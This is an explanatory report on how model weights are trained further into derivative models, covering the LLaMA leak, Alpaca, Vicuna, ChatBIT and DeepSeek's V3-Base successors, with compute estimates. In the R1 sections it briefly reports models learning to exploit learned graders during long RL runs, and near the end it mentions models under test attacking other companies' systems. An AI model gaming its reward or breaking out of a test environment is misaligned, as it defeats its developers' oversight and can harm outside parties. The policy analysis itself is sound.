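# Model weights as a base for continued training, distillation and derivative models

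## What model weights are and how they can be trained further

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the multipliers in that arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes.

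A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. It is a set of ordinary files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Further training produces a derivative model, which is a model made by changing another model's weights. A model's lineage is all the models linked to it, either through inherited weights or because one learned from another's outputs. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep their weights secret, so outsiders can get them only through a leak or theft.

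### What a copy includes

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, is a typical case. Its download page offers two checkpoints. DeepSeek-V3-Base is the base model, the checkpoint from which further training starts. It has had only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and a short extension to longer documents. The other checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3, is the chat model that the company then trained from it. The files hold 685 billion numbers, 671 billion in the model proper and 14 billion in a module that predicts one token further ahead. The release also includes code for running the model and a script for converting the weights out of the compact eight-bit format in which DeepSeek published them. This package is close to meeting the definition of an open-weight model in *How Open Must Language Models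 be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), which requires complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who holds open weights can modify them arbitrarily and disable any filter outside the model. The developer cannot recall copies of the weights.

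But DeepSeek's page lists no training data or training code, and it does not offer the tasks that the company used for reinforcement learning. Some releases include more. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major training stage, along with the data mixtures, settings and training code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) likewise comes with its datasets and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. A state that has stolen or downloaded a rival's best model should not expect to get this much material with it.

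The optimiser state is a less obvious missing item. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the optimiser is the algorithm that sets the size and direction of each change, using arrays of its own. *Phase-HDC* (2026) lists what typically persists between steps besides the weights, namely a higher-precision master copy of them and a record of past gradients (a gradient is the calculation of which way to adjust each weight). Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two such records for every weight. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek stored the master copy in 32 bits per weight and the two records in 16 bits each. Together these take eight bytes per weight, or more than five terabytes in total, compared with roughly one byte per weight in the download.

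Losing the optimiser state seems to matter little. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues discarded it at the start of each new round of training, because people who work from downloaded weights often do not have it. Their models were still about as good as models trained from scratch on all the data together. The larger of their two models had only about 10 billion weights, so the result was not tested at frontier scale.

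The same experiments suggest that the old data and the earlier checkpoints are worth more. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each training step, towards the end of pretraining; DeepSeek-V3's fell to about a thirtieth of its peak. Anyone who continues from the final checkpoint has to raise the rate again for the model to learn new material well, which makes it forget some of what it knew. Mixing in some of the original data repairs most of the damage, but an outsider has to find a substitute for that data. DeepSeek had an easier option when it trained V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, on a further 6 trillion tokens. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell and used a mix with 30 per cent old data. Someone with only the published V2 weights could not have done exactly the same.

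### Ways to make a new model from an old one

Continued pretraining takes an existing checkpoint and pretrains it further, usually on new or specialised text. Ibrahim and colleagues started with models trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text and trained them further on either a newer English corpus, with 5 per cent old data mixed in, or German text, with 25 per cent. This used a fraction of the computing needed to train from scratch on all the data. Continued pretraining is the natural way to give a model a new language or a large body of technical knowledge.

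All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples for V3. Supervised fine-tuning can teach only what the examples contain, so it matters who or what wrote them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not require example answers. The model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics or programming, a mechanical check such as running the code. An outsider training a copied model this way needs tasks of the right difficulty and graders that the model cannot exploit, neither of which comes with the weights. RL produced much of the strength of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the best-known successor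 of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs only those outputs, not the teacher's weights, and training on them is often plain supervised fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. It adds that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because the teacher must already exist, but can spread an ability quickly. Distillation also makes a model's lineage less clear. Many of the 1.5 million fine-tuning examples for DeepSeek-V3 came from an internal model of the R1 series, so the chat model descends from DeepSeek-V3-Base by weights and from an R1 model by outputs.

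Merging and pruning require little or no training. To merge models, a developer combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, for instance by averaging them, hoping to keep the strengths of each. To prune a model, a developer removes weights or whole layers that contribute little, then often trains the model briefly to recover lost performance.

### How much computing it takes

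A simple rule gives the computing for most of these stages. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

The factor of 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

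DeepSeek-V3 shows why the rule speaks of weights *used*. It is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its weights sit in blocks called experts, and in a typical layer each token passes through 8 of 256 of them, plus one that every token shares. Only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights work on any given token. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the sum is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

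Using all 671 billion weights would give an answer eighteen times too high. The rule is also only approximate. A more detailed count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12 to 20 per cent higher than the rule's estimate for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning follow the same formula, with their own token counts. RL takes more compute per token because the model must first generate its attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate them, another to score them with a frozen reference model, and the usual six operations per weight for the update, for a total of about ten operations per weight for each generated token.

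Measured this way, further training can take very little compute compared with the original training. DeepSeek reports that pretraining V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours and extending it to longer documents took 119,000. Post-training took 5,000, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically used under 1 per cent of the compute of the original training, and that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

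I would not lean too hard on such ratios.

The 5,000 hours exclude the R1-series model that generated many of V3's examples, and DeepSeek's figures cover only the official run, not the research and trial experiments before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used.

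### Why a test of a copy can understate it

A state that tests a copy of a rival's model can underestimate it in two ways, which call for different remedies. Its testers may fail to bring out abilities that the weights already have, or they may test well and the rival may later train the same weights into something better.

Elicitation means getting more out of a model without changing its weights, through better prompts, better tools or more tokens to work with. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one checkpoint twice on the same set of school mathematics problems. It scored 0.08 per cent when answers were cut off after 8 tokens and 93.18 per cent with a limit of 1,024 tokens. A competent tester would not set an eight-token limit, but subtler versions of this mistake are common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured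 the length of hacking task a model can complete four times out of five, based on the time a skilled human would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, that length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model when the testers let it use 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

The effect of extra inference compute on scores varies by subject and by model. On a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared successive generations of models from two companies and found that fixed budgets can increasingly understate what newer models can do, which makes a rival's latest model harder to assess. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough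 patience can keep reducing this error through further testing, since everything they need is in the copy or can be built around it.

Further training changes the weights, and prompting alone cannot reproduce everything it may add. The term "elicitation" does not always reflect this distinction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts fine-tuning as elicitation too, because a motivated attacker would do it, and acknowledges that there is no clear limit to how much a tester should try. For a state that holds a copy of the weights, it is more useful to distinguish unchanged from changed weights, because this separates what the copy can do today from what someone might train it to do.

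Some training mostly makes a model do more often what it already did rarely. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives the mathematics for reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the base model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the base model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, then training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^10, about 22,000. The success rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent. A tester who sampled one answer from the base model would almost certainly have seen a failure, but sampling and checking 1,000 would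 have given a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, and so a warning of what training could do.

The formula multiplies the old probability, so it has practically no effect where that probability is almost zero. To get past that point, a model needs something new, such as a stronger teacher's solutions or the results of a long search with tools, and sampling from the old copy does not reveal these gains in advance. Li and Liu stress that the name of the training method does not establish whether a model has gained new abilities. Supervised fine-tuning on a strong teacher's work may add them, and RL may only sharpen abilities the model already had.

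A state that obtains a rival's weights can test that one model, and test it well if it puts in the effort. It can also train its copy further to see what results, but with its own data and tasks instead of the rival's. The rival still has the same checkpoint, the earlier ones, the original data and the RL tasks, and can continue training. If the two states then agree to limit the model they have both examined, the agreement may soon cover a model that nobody runs any more because its descendants have replaced it. They could instead limit every model derived from it, but they would have to decide whether that includes a student trained only on its outputs, or a merge in which it supplied a fifth of the weights. They would also need a way to recognise such models.

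## Meta's leaked LLaMA weights and the models built on them

The first large leak of a language model's weights happened in March 2023, and within a month people had trained the leaked models into chatbots. The models, called LLaMA, were base models of up to 65 billion weights that Meta had announced in February. According to Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-weight version did better than OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, and the largest was competitive with Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM. The paper also reports promising results from fine-tuning on instructions.

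Researchers, officials and members of civil society could apply for the weights, and Meta sent them to those it approved. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Torrent users copy files from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Boughedda reported that a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and defended sharing models with researchers.

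In a June 2023 letter, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to stop the files spreading and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also pointed out that LLaMA wrote a note impersonating someone's son to ask for money, while ChatGPT refused. More broadly, they complained that a company can correct a model it runs itself when people abuse it, but not copies on other people's machines.

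Those copies soon ran on modest machines. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records the progress over a few days in mid-March. One programmer ran the 7-billion-weight model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Another ran it on a phone on 13 March at 26 seconds per token, and by the next day an older phone needed one second per token. Rounding each weight to four bits made this possible by shrinking the 7 billion weights to about 3.5 gigabytes. The rounded numbers differ from Meta's, but the model behaves much the same. An agreement that identified a model by its exact files would therefore have missed these copies even before anyone trained them further.

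### Alpaca and Vicuna

Also on 13 March, a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that follows instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that anyone could use for a fee, and had it produce 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. Supervised fine-tuning on the examples then took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

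Training Alpaca from LLaMA took 24 chip-hours. Pretraining that LLaMA model had taken about 82,000, so Alpaca added 0.03 per cent to the training time, excluding the time OpenAI used for the teacher model.

Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues published the data and the recipe at once and asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. They reasoned that the recipe already showed such a model could be made, so releasing the data and weights would add little risk. They were probably right that the work was easy to repeat, since anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could download the 52,000 examples for free and make something like Alpaca for under $100.

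The five student authors blindly compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test mostly covered everyday tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts, and the group warned that it was limited in scale and diversity. Alpaca also hallucinated more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. The group later took down its public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

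Vicuna followed on 30 March. A team from five universities made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The team did not have to pay for a teacher model's answers, because ChatGPT's users had already collected them. Training took a day on eight chips and cost about $300, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). Pretraining the base model had taken 135,000 chip-hours, about 700 times as many as the fine-tuning.

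The team wrote 80 questions in eight categories and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, score pairs of answers out of ten. Vicuna scored a total of 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 per cent, and the team advertised it as having more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. In a footnote, they called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but the figure was repeated much more widely than that caveat. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because even weak models scored well on this scale. LLaMA-13B with no fine-tuning scored 513 in its own comparison with Vicuna. The team also found that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers in programming and mathematics, where Vicuna was weak.

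### How much the imitators had learned

If $300 of training could bring a model to 90% of ChatGPT's quality, anyone with a decent base model could have caught up with the leading companies almost at once. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that idea. The researchers trained their own models in the same way as Alpaca and Vicuna, rather than testing those two directly, so that they could separately vary the base model (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, or LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion) and the amount of ChatGPT output (0.3 million to 150 million tokens). Most of the conversations came from ShareGPT, with others from a research collection and public chat servers.

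At first the results looked as good as Vicuna's. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model helped, but training on more ChatGPT output did not.

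The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the imitator trained on the most data and 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 per cent for plain LLaMA to 98 per cent for the imitator. In one example, the imitator copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list and a summary to explain a point about reinforcement learning, but the explanation was completely wrong. GPT-4's judgements followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', which casts doubt on Vicuna's score as well.

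Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained LLaMA on those alone. These are the scores on that test:

| Base model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

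ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow training closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger. Some of this may be due to answer format, because the test credits only exact matches, which favours a model that has learned to answer in a few words over one that has learned to chat. The 13-billion-parameter model's rise from 20 to 27 and its fall to 15 may therefore both overstate how much its knowledge changed.

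Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies most of what a model knows and that light fine-tuning teaches it to use that knowledge. This is plausible because Meta pretrained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest imitation set contained. If the conclusion is right, a state that holds a rival's base model could test that model's knowledge and skill to get a reasonable idea of what a chatbot lightly fine-tuned from it could do, even if the base model itself can barely hold a conversation.

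The study's conclusion has held up less well as a general claim about distillation. The study used only supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat, and it suggested that reinforcement learning or better data selection might do more. Later student models, especially those trained on the worked solutions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made large gains on hard tests. The study does establish that people, and models used as judges, can easily mistake a change in style for a gain in ability.

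### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in a Chinese defence journal in June, described ChatBIT, a LLaMA derivative for answering military questions and helping to analyse intelligence from public sources. Two of the paper's six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The news agency Reuters brought the paper to wide attention in November.

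The sources disagree about the base model. Pomfret and Pang (2024) call it Llama 2 13B in the Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, and say that Meta released it in February 2023. Meta released the original LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July 2023. The abstract of the Chinese paper names LLaMA-13B. Meta let the public download Llama 2 but had meant the original only for applicants it approved. If the abstract is right, a team with military members was working with weights that Meta had tried to restrict.

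The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned the model on them. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per record, that would be a ten-thousandth of the text used to pretrain LLaMA. The team then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on military questions using BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE.

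These are small margins on measures of wording, and Vicuna had no special military training. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, gives a more informative example from the paper, in which ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. This fits what Gudibande and colleagues found for narrow training. The Reuters report gave a much stronger impression, that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. That figure seems to come from an earlier claim by Vicuna's developers, who compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and used GPT-4 only as the judge.

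Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which bans military uses. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what training on them could have achieved. Her point is a good argument against any claim that ChatBIT was a generally stronger model, but a weaker one against a claim about a single narrow task, since 6,000 examples had been enough to change LLaMA's score on factual questions by several points.

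Montgomery's reply shows that Meta's terms could do little to restrict how its models were used. Pomfret and Pang note that Meta has few ways to enforce the terms on models it has made public, and Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". Days after the Reuters report, Meta was promoting Llama for American national security work (Fortune, 2024).

Nobody outside the project has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. Other Chinese work went further in combining Llama with other systems. Cheung describes a simulation at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state arms maker, in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar and separate reinforcement-learning agents made moment-to-moment adjustments. Scores for the jamming strategy rose by 25 to 31 per cent, a gain that testing Llama 2 alone would not have measured.

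The United States was unusually well placed to judge all this, because an American company had made the base model and anyone could test it. Even so, the public learned of ChatBIT because its makers described it in a journal, about sixteen months after LLaMA's release. A state that had promised not to build such derivatives would presumably not publish a paper about one.

### Thefts and leaks since

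As of December 2026, no theft or leak of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed, but several incidents came close enough to cause confusion.

In April 2026 a small group in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located online. Anthropic said it was investigating, according to The Next Web. The group could use the model and might have distilled something from its answers, but they could not train its weights. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool (OECD, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, 2026). That software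 works with the model but contained none of its weights. The "escapes" that *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August were attacks by models under test on other companies' systems.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep it secret, and the company might not know or might not disclose it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading AI developers at roughly level 3 of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable state.

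The best-documented leak of restricted weights is still that of LLaMA, a set of 2023 models that Meta was already sending to outside researchers. Weights that companies have released on purpose provide better evidence of what a well-funded developer can make from a strong base model.

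## DeepSeek-V3-Base: one set of weights and its successors

DeepSeek published the checkpoint DeepSeek-V3-Base in December 2024 and built its main models on it for the next year. R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all derive from its 671 billion weights. DeepSeek published enough about how it trained them to estimate what each round of further training took and what it changed. In 2026 the company replaced the whole line with models it had pretrained from scratch.

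### R1-Zero and the GRPO method

The first successor, R1-Zero, was an experiment. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning on example answers. They suspected that human examples would narrow the ways the model tried to solve problems.

A program graded the attempts by fixed rules. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and the program compared it with the known answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, the program ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, went to attempts that put their reasoning between two markers before the answer. The researchers avoided using another model to grade these tasks because, in long training runs, a model tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problems.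 The questions included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the current model makes a group of attempts, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage:

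A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are then:

- each correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training raises the probability of the four correct attempts and lowers that of the twelve wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries would produce a success in only about 1.6 per cent of groups of 16. GRPO therefore works mainly on problems that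 the model can already solve sometimes, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether RL adds abilities or reveals existing ones.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is the average over the group of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability given by the model that produced the attempt. The clip removes any benefit from making a good attempt more than 1 + ε times as likely in one round. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

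These constraints were weak. The team set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to V3-Base for long. By Li and Liu's formula, a penalty this small, measured from a changing reference, hardly limits how much RL can raise an answer's probability.

GRPO also saves a lot of memory when training a model this large. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

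Each training step covered 512 attempts at 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final score to 86.7 per cent.

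The model also learned to write much longer solutions in which it checked and revised its own work. Some of this behaviour appeared late. The word "wait", a sign that the model was reconsidering a step, was almost absent early in the run, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became common only after step 8,000, so a checkpoint from halfway through would have shown little of this behaviour. Around step 8,000, the team also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and scores jumped.

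The rise looks larger because it is measured from 15.6 per cent, the score of a base model that had never learned to answer questions in the required form. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, scored 39.2 per cent on the same test. But V3 is not an independent baseline, because its fine-tuning examples included outputs from the R1 series. DeepSeek was therefore already working with a reasoning model when it published the base model.

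V3-Base was also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues say that its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so it could already produce plausible solutions to select from during training. The crawled web pages also held many answers written by OpenAI's models, which is relevant to later allegations that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models.

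### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English in one answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. Guo and colleagues made R1 in four stages:

1. They collected a few thousand readable solutions, largely by having people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite R1-Zero's correct attempts, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them. The result was Dev1.
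2. They trained Dev1 by RL on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.
3. They had Dev2 solve many problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and the like, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. This produced Dev3.
4. They ran a second round of RL on Dev3 for 1,700 steps, which gave R1. Models trained on preferences graded the general tasks, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer use taught the model to exploit them.

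The scores below are percentages. GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 6.7 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 25.6 |
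| Dev3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 44.8 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and worse on science questions. It also did worse on China's high-school mathematics olympiad, scoring 78.8 per cent to R1-Zero's 88.1. R1's extra training stages mostly improved how well it followed instructions and handled practical programming. A company's released product can thus be weaker on some tests than a model it made along the way, though DeepSeek published both.

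The third stage matters most for tracing lineage because it restarted from V3-Base instead of continuing from Dev2. R1 therefore contains none of the weight changes that RL made in R1-Zero or Dev2, and it learned from those models only through text in its training data. This gives R1 a mixed lineage, like that of the V3 chat model.

That transfer took less than 0.1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain V3, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. The 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and the team went through them two or three times. The training raised the base model's AIME score to 78.1 per cent. Someone who had V3-Base and those examples could have reproduced most of R1's ability without running any RL. DeepSeek also used the same examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

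### What R1 cost

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* lists three items, all in hours on Nvidia's H800 chip: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rent of $2 an hour. The R1-Zero run took 512 chips a little over eight days. Set against V3's pretraining on the same type of chip, that is

147,000 / 2,664,000 ≈ 5.5 per cent.

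The table omits the team's experiments before the main runs, which used a model with 30 billion weights and a different type of chip. It also omits failed runs, salaries, and the work of the people who rewrote solutions, checked answers and assembled the questions. The pretraining figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has similar gaps, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 5.5 per cent. For a state repeating the work from the published recipe, 147,000 hours may be a fair guide, because it could skip many of the approaches that failed, but a state trying to invent the recipe would need more.

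The size of R1-Zero's training run relative to V3's pretraining also depends on the unit. Assuming its 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each (the length changed during the run), at about ten operations per weight per token, the run used 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6 per cent of V3's pretraining. In chip-hours, it was 3.8 per cent. The gap probably arises because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A rule that measured further training as a share of pretraining would therefore count this run as about six times larger in chip-hours than in FLOP.

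### V3.1: more pretraining on the old checkpoint

After updating both the chat model and R1 in the spring of 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1 in August, combining the two product lines in one model that can either answer at once or reason first. According to its announcement, DeepSeek continued pretraining V3 on another 840 billion tokens, mainly to help it handle long documents. According to the V3.1 model card, this training started from the original V3 base checkpoint and used 630 billion tokens with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 209 billion with texts of up to 128,000.

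V3.1's extension used 840 billion tokens, 5.7 per cent as many as the original pretraining. Its share of chip-hours was probably much larger, because the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones grows with the length of the text. The model card's figures imply that V3's original extension to long texts used about 126 billion tokens, and it took 119,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 840 billion tokens would take nearly 800,000 chip-hours, or 30 per cent of the pretraining total. This estimate is probably too high, since a larger share of V3.1's tokens came in the shorter texts and DeepSeek may have become more efficient, but the true figure could easily exceed R1's 147,000 chip-hours.

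Compared with the updated R1 from May, V3.1 in its reasoning mode did slightly better at mathematics and slightly worse on GPQA Diamond. Its large gains were in agent tasks, which take many steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line. Without the reasoning mode, it resolved 66.0 per cent of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test, against 45.4 per cent for DeepSeek's March chat model. DeepSeek credits post-training for the improved use of tools, but nobody outside the company can say how much the extra pretraining contributed, because DeepSeek changed both at once.

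### V3.2: a new mechanism in old weights

V3.2, released in December 2025, gives a cleaner comparison. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company changed the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one, without training a new model from scratch. In V3.1, attention used all the earlier tokens. In V3.2, a small added component called an indexer scores them, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 64.

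DeepSeek trained this change into the latest V3.1 base checkpoint in two steps. First it froze all the old weights and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the existing attention weighted most. Then it turned on token selection and trained all the weights together on another 943.7 billion tokens, so that the old weights could adapt.

To isolate the effect, the company gave an experimental version the same post-training as its predecessor and found about the same scores on standard tests and in public votes. Nearly a trillion tokens of further training had made the model cheaper to run on long texts but left its abilities roughly unchanged. A rival who looked only at the token count would have estimated poorly what this stage added. The saving did help indirectly, because it makes RL cheaper on tasks with long solutions.

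DeepSeek then spent the equivalent of more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost on post-training. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, post-training took over 266,000 chip-hours, compared with 5,000 for V3 a year before. DeepSeek trained separate specialists from the V3.2 base checkpoint in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It used their outputs to fine-tune the final model, much as it had used Dev2's outputs to train R1, and then ran thousands of steps of RL on mixed tasks.

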